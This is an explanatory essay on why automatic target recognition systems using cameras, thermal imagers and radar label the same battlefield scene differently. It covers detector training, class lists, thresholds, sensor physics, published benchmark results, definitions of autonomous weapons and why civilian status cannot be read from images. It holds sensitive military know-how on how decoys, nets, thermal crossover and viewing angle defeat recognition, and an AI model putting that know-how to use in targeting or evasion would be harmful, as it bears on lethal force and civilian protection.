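# Why perception algorithms disagree about the same battlefield scene, and what follows for autonomous targeting

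## How a scene becomes a label and a target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels possible military targets in sensor data. The data may come from a camera on a drone, a thermal imager on a helicopter or a radar on an aircraft. The job is older than the software: early radar operators listened to the returning signal and judged by ear what kind of aircraft had produced it. Current systems mostly use neural networks, programs that learn to recognise objects from labelled examples. For each object they report a place in the image, a class, and a confidence score, which is a number between 0 and 1 attached to the class. (The score need not equal the chance that the class is right.)

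Two such systems can process images of the same ground, taken at the same moment, and return different reports. One or both may be wrong. The reports may also differ without either being wrong, for example because one system has a class called "military truck" and the other has only "truck". The following example, in which the objects, labels and scores are all invented, illustrates the range of disagreements. Four objects stand near a road, and three recognition systems cover them, each with its own sensor and trained network.

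| Object (invented scene) | Visible-light system | Thermal system | Radar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Civilian pickup carrying pipes | military truck 0.62 | car 0.80 | truck 0.58 |
| 2. Friendly armoured carrier | tank 0.71 | armoured vehicle 0.77 | armoured vehicle 0.69 |
| 3. Inflatable tank | tank 0.93 | nothing | unknown object 0.40 |
| 4. Enemy truck under a net | nothing | truck 0.66 | truck 0.60 |

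All three systems report some kind of vehicle for the pickup and the carrier, but they disagree about whether a vehicle is present for the inflatable tank and the netted truck. The inflatable tank received the highest score in the table, 0.93.

### From sensor to target report

A sensor turns light, heat or radio echoes into an array of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Either the sensor or the recognition software then corrects, stabilizes and averages the frames. The division between the two is not clear-cut, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the first chapter of a textbook on automatic target recognition. Two systems using the same lens may therefore start from different images. The software also receives the platform's position and altitude, the time and perhaps a laser range, and uses these to convert a point in the image into a map location.

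The traditional design has two stages. A prescreener marks whatever stands out from the background, ranks the marks by strength and sends the strongest to a classifier, a model that assigns a class to an object already located. The classifier rejects the clutter and labels the rest. In the textbook chapter's example, one prescreener must send 8 candidates to catch 95 percent of the targets, and another must send 64. The classifier can handle only a limited number of candidates, so if a system has room for eight, a truck under a net that ranks ninth never gets a label, however good the classifier is. Many neural networks merge the two stages into a single detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a class and a score.

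For the pickup, the visible-light system's full output might be military truck 0.62, civilian truck 0.30, and everything else 0.08. Some systems report only the top entry, which leaves out the 0.30 for civilian truck. The system then applies a threshold, the score above which it reports an object or acts on it. The table assumes a threshold below 0.40, so every entry passes. At 0.70, the radar system would report nothing, while the visible-light system would still wrongly report two objects as tanks.

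With video, the software links an object's boxes from frame to frame into a track. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that without this step, a single rock could produce 30 false alarms per second. Tracking reduces these to one persistent false object. Labels can change along a track as the object turns or the sensor switches modes, so two systems may agree at one moment and differ a few seconds later.

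The system outputs a target report with a location, class, score, and perhaps an image. Bandwidth often limits how much of the report is sent on. An operator who checks the label on a screen may also see poorer data than the software had. In the chapter's example, the software receives 120 frames per second at 14 bits per pixel, and the human viewer gets 30 frames at 8 bits, with graphics drawn on top.

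### How a detector learns from labelled examples

A neural detector learns what a truck looks like from labelled examples. Developers collect images, and people draw a box around every object of interest and pick its class from a fixed list. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, explains that target recognition in satellite images, radar images and drone feeds usually relies on a convolutional neural network. In this type of network, small grids of weights slide across the image and produce high values wherever a certain local pattern occurs. Early layers pick out edges and spots, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as a wheel or a gun barrel.

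Training begins with random weights, so the first boxes and classes are nonsense. A formula called the loss measures how far they lie from the human labels. In simplified form, for one object:

loss = −ln(*p*) + λ × (box error)

Here *p* is the score that the network gave to the correct class. The box error grows as the network's box differs more from the human-drawn one, and λ is a number the developers choose to set how much the box error counts relative to the class error. If the object is a truck and the network gives "truck" a score of 0.9, the first term is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. The training program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, moves each weight a small step in that direction, and takes the next batch of images. After many thousands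 of steps, the developers test the network on images they kept out of training.

The program lowers the average loss over the whole collection, but it doesn't determine which objects the remaining errors fall on. Two networks can reach the same average while getting different objects wrong.

The labels are human judgments too. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that what testers call image truth is closer to expert opinion, because parts of a vehicle fade into the background in a thermal image and someone has to decide whether an antenna, a bush in front or a net draped over the vehicle belongs inside the box. Two teams with different rules will train detectors that draw different boxes, each correct by its own team's rules. A network can also assign only the classes on its list, so one with no decoy class cannot label anything a decoy.

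### From report to weapon

A labelled object becomes a target only after further decisions. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO targeting as a cycle of six phases, which in practice overlap and loop back. Before the cycle starts, the alliance's council approves broad sets of targets. In the first phase, the commander turns political aims into military tasks. In the second, staff analyse, vet, validate, nominate and prioritise particular targets to produce a ranked list. In the third, a weapon is matched to each target. Ekelhof, who drew on conversations with more than fifty practitioners, suggests that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If so, a wrong label from recognition software can enter the process well before anyone chooses a weapon, though several people then have a chance to catch it.

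The chance shrinks when there is less time. Airwars narrates a fictional strike in which an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a man whom software has rated seven out of ten for how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Its software labels trucks, large boxes and "military-aged males", and the analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with recent attacks and recommends a strike. The story illustrates how labels accumulate, though it is not evidence about any real attack. None of the drone's labels amounts to a finding that the boxes hold weapons, which the analyst infers in a hurry.

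At the end of the chain is the weapon, and missile engineers treat its success as a product of probabilities. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives a simple version for a single shot:

*P*(kill) = *P*(hit) × *P*(detection) × missile reliability × weapon reliability

If each factor is 0.9, the result is about 0.66. The formula has no term for the chance that the object is not a target, for example that the "military truck" is a pickup full of pipes.

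### Where decision support ends and autonomy begins

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets on a screen or in a list, and people decide what to do. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to fire.

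Semi-autonomous weapons may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses an example to show that this limit is imprecise. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, their recognition software has to determine which vehicles belonged to the original group, so the operator has only loosely selected the tanks they attack.

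The same detector can serve in a weapon that selects its own targets or in one that needs an operator's approval. Just Security reports that the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can run the whole mission cycle by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The Israeli Harpy, which has homed in on enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of autonomy long before modern image recognition. Permission to act matters as much as technical ability. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that, contrary to a common belief, American policy does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard without an agreed definition, and in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the whole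 directive.

The draft *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on LAWS, the responsible United Nations expert group, similarly characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still falls in this category if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. The chair explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that this is also true if an operator names a class of targets but the system determines which objects within it to engage. The group adopted its final report, which includes a characterisation of these weapons, on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that it remained open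 after the November talks whether any future measures would bind states.

In the invented scene, suppose an operator activates an autonomous weapon against "military trucks on this road", with a threshold of 0.60. The weapon may attack the pickup if it carries the visible-light system, but the thermal system labels the pickup "car", which would not match the target description. With decision support, either label would first go to a person, who might ask for a second look.

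### Four kinds of disagreement

Two reports can differ over whether anything is there. The visible-light system reports a tank where the thermal system reports nothing, and the reverse is true for the netted truck. A report of nothing is ambiguous because the software may have examined the spot and rejected it, found an object but scored it below the threshold, or never listed the spot as a candidate.

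They can also assign different classes to the same object, such as "military truck", "car" and "truck" for the pickup. Some labels differ only in how specific they are. Class lists usually form a tree, in which a T-72 is a tank and a tank is an armoured vehicle, so "tank" and "armoured vehicle" can both be true of one object. The carrier is not a tank, so the two labels cannot both be true of it. Some systems use a separate network for each level of the tree, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a system's broad label may then not match its specific one.

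Disagreements about an object's edges are less obvious, and the table has no column for them. One detector may draw its box around the pickup and the overhanging pipes, while another draws it around the body alone. Systems also differ in the point they report as the location, which may be the centre of the box, the brightest spot or the place where the vehicle touches the ground. These differences matter when someone compares reports, because a rule must determine whether two reports concern the same object. If the rule allows a gap of three metres, two reports that place the same truck four metres apart will count as two trucks.

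The last kind of disagreement concerns whether an object is friendly or enemy, military or civilian. Shape often does not settle this. The textbook chapter's example is the T-72, a tank that both an enemy and a NATO army may field. In the invented scene, all three systems report an armoured vehicle of some sort for object 2, but none reports that it is friendly. A class name can also imply status. Labelling the pickup a "military truck" asserts something that "truck" leaves open, and testers have to choose whether the civilian version of a military truck counts as a correct detection or a false alarm. Disagreements about side or status have the gravest consequences because the law of war depends on status, and they are also the hardest to express with the labels in the table.

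### The disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is the share of objects to which two systems give different labels:

disagreement rate = objects with different labels ÷ all objects compared

"Nothing" has to count as a label, or the disagreement rate would leave out missed objects. In the invented scene, the thermal and radar systems differ on the pickup and the inflatable tank, so they disagree on 2 of 4 objects, or 50 percent. The visible-light and radar systems differ on all four if the wording must match exactly, but on only two if a broader label counts as agreeing with a narrower one. A published disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to match labels.

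Average accuracy does not determine this number. Take two systems that each label 90 of 100 vehicles correctly. If they fail on ten different vehicles each, they disagree on 20. If they fail on the same ten and give the same wrong labels, they never disagree, and a comparison of their outputs would reveal no error at all. In general, with *e* for the share of objects that each system gets wrong, *b* for the share that both get wrong, and *w* for the share on which both are wrong in different ways,

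disagreement rate = 2(*e* − *b*) + *w*

If the errors were independent, *b* would be 1 percent here and the disagreement rate 18 or 19 percent. Real systems may share more or fewer errors, and the only way to find out is to compare them object by object.

Summary curves have the same limitation. Testers often plot the share of targets found against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves, and use the area under the curve as a single figure of merit. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that curves of different shapes can enclose the same area. One system may then be the better choice where false alarms must be rare, and the other where misses must be rare. The chapter reports an alternative from S. G. Alsing's dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, which compares competing classifiers on each data point. This comparison requires every individual output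 from both systems on the same test images, which a single accuracy figure does not preserve.

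## What cameras, thermal imagers and radar each record

The three systems in the invented scene measure different physical quantities. A visible-light camera records the sunlight or lamplight that surfaces reflect. A thermal imager records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, and a radar records echoes of its own radio pulses. The truck under the net can therefore be missing from one image and obvious in another before any recognition software runs.

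### Visible light

A camera pixel records how much light a patch of the scene reflects towards the lens, usually in red, green and blue separately. That amount depends on both the lighting and the surface. The image shows colour, texture, painted markings and sharp outlines, but gives no direct information about what lies beneath the paint.

Of the three sensors, the camera offers the best chance of telling the pickup from a military truck, because it records the pickup's paint, windows and load of pipes. The visible-light system in the example still labelled the pickup a military truck, so that error comes from the software. The inflatable tank exposes a limit of the sensor itself, because the camera receives the same light from the decoy as from a real tank if the paint and outline are good enough. A net in the colours of the surrounding ground breaks up the outline of the truck beneath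 it.

Darkness takes away most of a visible-light camera's signal. *Cross-modal Offset-guided Dynamic Alignment and Fusion for Weakly Aligned UAV Object Detection* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on DroneVehicle, a public collection of 28,439 pairs of visible and infrared drone images that includes many night scenes. It uses average precision (AP), the usual score for summarizing a detector's performance across all thresholds, which runs from 0 to 100 percent. The detector YOLOv5s reached 62.1 percent on the visible images and 70.7 percent on the infrared ones. The gap was wide for freight cars (43.8 against 60.8) and small for buses (87.1 against 89.5). However, another detector, R³Det, did better on freight cars in visible light (24.5) than in infrared (16.6).

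Smoke also affects the sensors unequally. Its particles are often about as large as a wavelength of visible light, so they scatter that light strongly. Most thermal imagers use infrared with a wavelength about twenty times longer, which passes through thin smoke much better. Radar waves are centimetres long and pass through almost unhindered. Thick or hot smoke can still block a thermal imager's view, and armies have smokes designed to do this.

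The detail a sensor records depends on how many pixels the object covers. Suppose a visible camera and a thermal imager both have a 20-degree field of view and look straight down from 1,000 metres, so each image is about 353 metres wide. The visible camera has 3,840 pixels across, or one for every 9 centimetres, so a five-metre pickup is 54 pixels long. The thermal imager has 640, or one for every 55 centimetres, so the same pickup is nine pixels long and the pipes blend into the cargo bed. From 3,000 metres, the pickup is only three pixels long in the thermal image. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) notes that such tiny targets often have too little structure for reliable identification. A detector may still find the warm spot, but it will have little evidence for the label it attaches.

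### Heat, and the hours when it gives nothing away

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and the warmer it is, the more it gives off. Its surface also reflects infrared from the surroundings. In simplified form, the signal from one patch of surface is

signal = ε × *B*(*T*) + (1 − ε) × *B*(*T*₀)

Here *T* is the temperature of the patch, *T*₀ is the temperature of whatever it reflects, and *B* is the radiation of an ideal emitter at a given temperature. The emissivity ε is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Most paint, soil and skin have emissivities above 0.9, so their thermal image is close to a map of temperature. Bare metal can have a far lower emissivity, so a warm metal object can look cold when it reflects a cold sky. For example, a metal panel might be at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.3, under a clear sky that radiates like an object at −30 °C. If *B* grows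 with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the panel gives the same signal as an ideal emitter at about −8 °C.

Emissivity also changes with the viewing angle, and an uncooled imager adds errors from its own heat and from drift in its circuits, as *Interference Factors and Compensation Methods when Using Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement* (2025) explains. Two thermal imagers on opposite sides of the road may therefore record different values for the same truck.

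In the invented scene, the thermal imager can pick out the enemy truck if its engine is warm and the net is loose enough to let the heat show. The inflatable tank has no engine, and its thin fabric soon reaches the temperature of the air and ground around it, so the thermal system reported nothing. A real tank has tonnes of steel that warm and cool slowly, so it tends to stand out for longer. The imager is poor at distinguishing the pickup from a military truck of similar size, because both have a warm engine, exhaust and tyres, and differently coloured paints look nearly alike in this band. Pipes at air temperature may not show, leaving a compact warm shape that software could classify as a car.

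The contrast can also vanish for a real vehicle. Sun-warmed metal and soil heat and cool at different rates, so their temperatures cross, often around dawn and dusk. At this thermal crossover, object and background give off nearly the same radiation. The contrast then reverses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-Based RGBT Object Detection*, show a daytime scene in which the ground is hotter than the people on it, so the people appear dark instead of bright, as they usually do. Two of the three detectors compared in the paper missed several of these people.

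The best recent measurements of how crossover affects detection concern small drones, which are harder targets than trucks. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center trained seven versions of the YOLO detector on CST Anti-UAV, a public set of thermal videos, and tested them on sequences kept out of training. Even the version with the fewest misses missed 42 percent of the drones, and 37 percent of its reports were false. A larger version missed 54 percent, but only 3 percent of its reports were false. Its miss rate was 38 percent without crossover and 65 percent with it. The videos' annotators had marked crossover on more than half of all the drones.

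Size and background mattered as well. The same detector missed 71 percent of drones whose bounding boxes covered less than 64 pixels, the area of an 8-by-8 square, but 34 percent of those between 256 and 1,024 pixels. It missed 12 percent over water, 22 percent against the sky and 68 percent in urban scenes. These conditions overlap, since a drone in front of a sunlit façade may be tiny, low in contrast and surrounded by clutter. Lenhard and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effects. The detector also did badly on the largest drones, probably because they made up at most 1 percent of the annotated examples rather than because of any physical limit.

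Two thermal imagers may record different kinds of radiation. Mid-wave imagers work at roughly 3 to 5 micrometres, where daytime images contain a good deal of reflected sunlight. Long-wave imagers work at about 7 to 14 micrometres, where emitted heat dominates. Processing inside the camera adds further differences because it reduces each pixel's signal from 12 to 16 bits to 8, often with a setting that changes from frame to frame. In one sequence, the overall contrast jumped and the detector lost a drone that was still plainly visible.

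The benchmark tests the camera's influence fairly directly, because two long-wave cameras filmed the same flights from slightly different viewpoints. A detector trained on images from the first camera, made by InfraTec, scored 61 percent AP on images from the second, made by FLIR, nearly matching the 63 percent of a detector trained on FLIR images. The detector trained on FLIR images scored 46 percent on InfraTec images, compared with 69 percent for the one trained on InfraTec images. Changing the thermal camera can therefore change what a detector finds, and the size of the loss depends on which camera supplied the training images.

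### Radio echoes

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses sideways and downwards from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from along the flight path into an image. It works at night and through cloud. The brightness of a spot depends on how strongly the objects there reflect the pulse back to the antenna. A smooth tilted plate, even a steel one, looks dark because it reflects the pulse away from the antenna. Two surfaces at a right angle, such as the side of a truck and the road, send the pulse straight back and look bright. If the truck turns a few degrees, some of these bright points fade and others appear.

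Part of the sensitivity comes from the radar's wavelength, which is 3.1 centimetres at a frequency of 9.6 gigahertz. If one part of a vehicle moves 8 millimetres further from the antenna, its echo travels an extra 16 millimetres, about half a wavelength, and may cancel a neighbouring echo that it previously reinforced. Echoes from the many small reflectors within one pixel combine in this way, which gives radar images a grainy pattern called speckle. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, conclude that even small changes of angle can alter a target's dominant echoes, so two views of the same vehicle may look less alike and two different vehicles may look more alike.

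Height causes a further distortion, because radar places each echo by its distance from the antenna. The top of a tree is closer to an airborne radar than its foot, so its echo lands too near the radar and may cover a vehicle standing there. This is layover. Behind the tree lies a radar shadow, a strip that no pulse reaches. On flat ground, for an object of height *h* and a radar looking down at an angle ψ below the horizontal (the depression angle),

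shadow length = *h* ÷ tan ψ, and layover shift = *h* × tan ψ

In a radar image, a 10-metre tree viewed from 15 degrees above the horizontal casts a 37-metre shadow, and its top appears less than 3 metres from its true position. At 60 degrees, the shadow shrinks to 6 metres and the displacement grows to 17 metres. The same row of trees can therefore hide different vehicles from two radars flying at different heights.

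In the invented scene, the truck under the net is the easiest object for radar, since an ordinary net lets most of the pulse through (one with metal fibres would not). The inflatable tank's thin fabric also reflects little, so the tank may show up only through a metal blower or frame, which fits the label "unknown object". The pickup's steel pipes can appear very bright when the radar beam hits them side-on and nearly vanish from another direction. The radar can measure the carrier's length and the arrangement of its bright points, but it can't detect a flag painted on the side.

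Long radio waves can penetrate foliage, but the antennas they need are hard to fit on a small drone, and no other lightweight sensor solves the problem of seeing through leaves. In *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, Jain and Kothari (2026) placed a white foam board behind about 30 centimetres of vegetation and scanned it with a laser for nine minutes. The scan contained 29.3 million points, but the board did not stand out from the leaves. They rate visible cameras as weak under dense canopy and thermal cameras as degraded by it.

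### What ATRNet-STAR measured

For three decades, most research on recognising vehicles in radar images relied on MSTAR, an American collection covering ten vehicle types, recorded mostly on open grass. Modern networks label nearly 99 percent of its images correctly. To provide a harder test, China's National University of Defense Technology built *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers 40 civilian vehicle types, from mini cars to trucks and special vehicles.

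A contractor parked the vehicles in a city, at a factory, on sandstone, in woodland and on bare soil. The woodland and bare-soil data include only 11 vehicle types. A drone carrying the radar flew polygons around each site at 120 to 400 metres, mostly at night and never in rain, to obtain depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. It recorded in two radar bands, X (9.6 gigahertz) and Ku (14.6 gigahertz), except in the city, where it recorded only in X. The radar used four polarizations, which are the combinations of horizontal and vertical wave orientation in sending and receiving. Fourteen people then drew boxes around the vehicles in the radar images, using ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle stood.

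The dataset contains 194,324 images at a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres. That total counts each polarization and each of two map projections as a separate image, so it represents roughly 24,000 distinct views.

Liu, Li and colleagues trained ten classifiers under some conditions and tested them under others. For three of them, the table gives the share of vehicles assigned to the right type. ConvNeXt is a general image network, SARATR-X was first trained on other radar images, and HDANet also learns to separate the vehicle from the ground. A random guess would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

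| Training condition → test condition | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | HDANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions → all conditions | 96.0 | 96.4 | 89.1 |
| X band → Ku band | 88.4 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Horizontal polarization → the other three | 83.1 | 84.6 | 63.1 |
| Depression angle 15° → 30° | 63.2 | 58.1 | 54.0 |
| Depression angle 15° → 60° | 21.3 | 20.5 | 12.3 |
| Viewing direction 0–60° → 60–360° | 21.1 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
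| Open ground → city, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 |

Changing the radar's band or polarization lowers a network's accuracy, but a large change in viewing angle lowers it far more. A network trained only on 15-degree images is wrong on about four in five 60-degree images, even though the vehicle and radar are the same.

These losses reflect the networks' failure to apply what they learned at one angle to another, not just the physics of imaging. In the first row, the same networks get about 96 percent right across every angle, so the images evidently still contain enough information to tell the types apart. That figure may be inflated, because the images were split randomly between training and testing, and the same view of a vehicle could occur in both sets in different polarizations. Smaller training sets explain only part of the drop. In another test, ConvNeXt learned from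 about 18,000 images covering mixed conditions, slightly fewer than in the viewing-direction test, and still labelled 81.6 percent correctly among 50 types.

The results in the last row have even more causes. Trees and buildings add layover and shadow, and the networks may also have relied on the plain background of their training images. In the woodland, ConvNeXt was right 4.2 percent of the time and HDANet 27.6 percent. Both were tested on identical images, so the 23-point gap between them must come from software.

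### Two working cameras, two positions

Many drones carry a visible and a thermal camera side by side, and the two can disagree on where an object is even when both work perfectly. One cause is parallax, the shift that comes from looking from two places. If the lenses are 10 centimetres apart and aligned for objects 100 metres away, an object at 50 metres will appear about two pixels off in the thermal imager from the earlier example. Timing can cause a larger error. If one camera fires a tenth of a second after the other, a car moving at 15 metres per second has travelled 1.5 metres, which is about 14 thermal pixels from a height of 200 metres. If the drone turns suddenly between the two exposures, the whole image shifts.

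A few pixels hardly matter for a large object. Testers usually count a box as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box, divided by the area the two cover together, is at least 0.5. For two equal boxes of width *w*, one shifted sideways by *d*, that ratio is

overlap = (*w* − *d*) ÷ (*w* + *d*)

A 5-pixel shift between paired visible and thermal images reduces the overlap (intersection over union) between an object's two boxes to 0.82 for a vehicle 50 pixels wide and 0.41 for a person 12 pixels wide. At 0.41, a detector that found the person would still be scored with a miss and a false alarm. Twelve pixels is a realistic size, since objects average 11.7 pixels in RGBTDronePerson, a set of 6,125 image pairs that Zhang and colleagues used. People on bicycles and other fast riders shift most, and the direction and distance vary within a single pair, so moving the whole image by a fixed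 amount cannot correct every shift.

In DroneVehicle, the shifts are smaller but common. Liu, Luo and colleagues report that about 35 percent of boxes are visibly misaligned, mostly by up to 15 pixels. Ming, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Severe Cross-Modal Misalignment*, found that most offsets were between 1 and 5 pixels. Zhang and colleagues selected the worst-aligned third of the training pairs and a matching test set. On these, the AP of a detector designed for misaligned pairs fell from about 73 to 62 percent, and that of their own detector fell from 76.5 to 70.6 percent. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop.

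Software can correct some of this misalignment. Ming and colleagues rotated, stretched and moved the infrared images of DroneVehicle until the offsets reached tens or hundreds of pixels, and a detector that first estimates the distortion still scored 69.7 percent. But they applied a single distortion across each image, as a badly mounted camera would, whereas a rider who moves between exposures shifts relative to the background. *DOD-SA* (2025) instead locates each object separately in each band.

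Even when visible and infrared images are correctly aligned, they can contradict each other about the same place, a problem Liu, Luo and colleagues call modality conflict. At night, a warm truck may be bright in infrared but too dark to see in the visible image. Software that gives each band a fixed weight can dilute the infrared signal with the empty visible one and miss the truck, or confuse it with a neighbouring object.

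Human annotations of the same scene can also differ between sensors. DroneVehicle has separate annotations for each band, and Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *MO R-CNN* that the two sets sometimes disagree on an object's class as well as its box. They attribute this to both the sensors and inconsistent labelling, but do not say how often it happens. Liu, Luo and colleagues trained on the infrared annotations because these are more complete. That is sensible, but it treats the infrared image as correct, so a visible-light detector could lose points for reporting what a person would see in the visible-light image.

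### What would remain with perfect software

If each sensor had software that extracted all the information in its data, the visible-light system would no longer mistake a pickup full of pipes for a military truck, provided the image was sharp enough. The loss of accuracy between radar angles would shrink, since the 96 percent result suggests that the radar data contain much of the necessary information. Parallax errors would disappear wherever the software had the distance to the object.

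Software cannot recover information that never reached the sensor. A truck in radar shadow returns no echo, and an unlit truck at night reflects no light to a camera. During complete thermal crossover, a vehicle and the road produce the same thermal signal. Pipes on a truck that are thinner than a pixel blend into the cargo bed, and cameras that fire at different moments record a moving car in different places. A perfect thermal system would at least report "cannot tell" during crossover instead of "nothing", which an operator could easily read as an empty road.

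Even if each system made the best use of its own data, some would still contradict each other outright. If a system has only a visible image of a flawless inflatable tank, "tank" may be the most reasonable label, while a radar system with equally good software would detect far too little metal for a real tank.

Such limits apply to every system with the same type of sensor, so a second thermal detector is a weak check on the first. In the building scenes of the German benchmark, the drones that all seven detectors missed clustered along a façade, mostly where the annotators had marked crossover. Low contrast is probably not the whole explanation, however, because some of the shared misses lay outside the marked areas and all seven detectors were trained on the same videos.

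## Class lists, confidence scores and thresholds

Two systems can report different things from the same image, even when their early layers pick out the same tracks, turret and gun barrel. Their reports also depend on the class list, which developers choose, and the confidence threshold, which someone sets, and neither choice is visible in the image.

### A network can only use the labels on its list

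Many classifiers produce one raw number per class and convert these numbers into scores with a formula called softmax:

score of class *k* = e^(*z*ₖ) ÷ (sum of e^(*z*) over all classes on the list)

Here *z*ₖ is the raw number for class *k*. The scores always add up to 1, so each class's score depends on the other classes on the list. Suppose an image of a tank produces raw numbers of 3 for tank, 2 for truck, 1 for background and 0 for car. The scores are then tank 0.64, truck 0.24, background 0.09 and car 0.03. If the list has no tank class and the other raw numbers stay the same, truck rises to 0.67, although the evidence for a truck has not changed. The system with the shorter list therefore reports a truck with slightly more confidence than the other system reports a tank.

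Other networks score each class separately, so every score can be low and the system may report nothing. This is especially likely if the training images contained unlabelled tanks, because the network then learned to treat tanks as background.

How detailed a class list should be depends on its use. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank or a truck. Targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, a later Russian tank, because the difference can have operational, legal and escalation consequences. A system built for analysts could label every vehicle in a column correctly and still be of little use to a commander who is allowed to attack only T-90s. Detailed labels also go out of date as armies modify their vehicles. Pierson complains that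 approval procedures freeze models at one point in time, so an approved system may have an older class list than a newer system used alongside it.

Road-safety researchers sometimes merge classes instead. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, count cars and trucks as one group when they score a detector, because confusing the two does not endanger anyone on the road. The same confusion could be fatal with a weapon that is allowed to attack trucks but not cars.

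### Wrong and disputed labels

Two teams can share a class list and still apply it differently. Radar images are particularly hard to label because a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of wrong labels on the recognition of ten military vehicle types in the MSTAR radar collection. An ordinary network identified 86.4 percent of the test images correctly when 20 percent of the training labels were changed at random, and 54.9 percent when 60 percent were changed.

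In a harder test of how networks respond to bad labels, Fu and colleagues trained them on four vehicle types with 30 percent of the labels wrong, then tested them on versions of the vehicles that were not in the training images. One version of the T-72 appeared in 573 images. The ordinary network classified it correctly in 291 of them, a method called DivideMix, which is designed to filter out suspect labels, in 314, and the researchers' own method in 463. The ordinary network and the researchers' method must therefore have disagreed on at least 172 images, or 30 percent. The ordinary network most often misclassified this tank as a BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, while DivideMix most often misclassified it as a BRDM-2, a scout car.

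The test combines wrong labels with an unfamiliar version of the tank, so it can't show how much of the confusion the labels caused. The 30 percent is an experimental setting, not an estimate of the error rate in real military collections.

Errors in the test labels can distort a comparison too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rescored detectors after people had checked the labels of several public image collections. Scores generally fell on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, because the checked labels made the task harder and the detectors missed more objects. Scores rose slightly on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

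Sometimes there is no single correct label, because experts looking at the same image disagree. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) uses labels from several annotators and averages the scores of several detectors, counting a detector that found nothing as zero. If one detector out of three reports an object at 0.9 and the others miss it, the combined score is 0.3. If three analysts cannot agree whether a shape is a truck or a rock, a military developer could likewise keep all three answers, because a single label would leave their doubt out of the training data.

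### Why "civilian" is not a visual class

Sensors can record a tank's shape, colour and temperature, but not whether a person is a civilian. Under the law of war, civilian status depends mainly on whether the person belongs to an armed force, and protection from attack also depends on what the person is doing. For most objects, protection depends on how they are used. Two identical pickups may carry identical pipes, one to a building site and the other to a workshop that makes rockets. If their images are the same, any program that works from the image alone must give both the same label.

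The most informative score such a program could give is the share of similar pickups that serve a military purpose. If that share is 30 percent in one district and 3 percent in the next, the right score for the same image is 0.30 in the first and 0.03 in the second. Annotators without other records must also guess from appearance whether a pickup serves a military purpose, and a network trained on their labels learns to reproduce their guesses.

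A model predicts status from proxies, visible features that tend to go with it. The invented cases below show how three models would label four people if each model relied on a single proxy.

| Person (invented) | Clothing | Carried object | Vehicle | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer in an old camouflage jacket, with a spade, by a tractor | combatant | civilian | civilian | civilian |
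| Shepherd in a wool coat, with a rifle against wolves, by a car | civilian | combatant | civilian | civilian |
| Civilian in jeans, directing artillery fire by phone from a car | civilian | civilian | civilian | open to attack while doing so |
| Soldier in uniform, unconscious from wounds, with a slung rifle, by an army truck | combatant | combatant | combatant | protected from attack |

The models disagree about the farmer and the shepherd. They agree about the last two people, but anyone who relied on their labels to decide whom to attack would get both wrong. Models that all work from appearance can therefore mislead even when they agree. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but a network has no such presumption unless its developers build one in.

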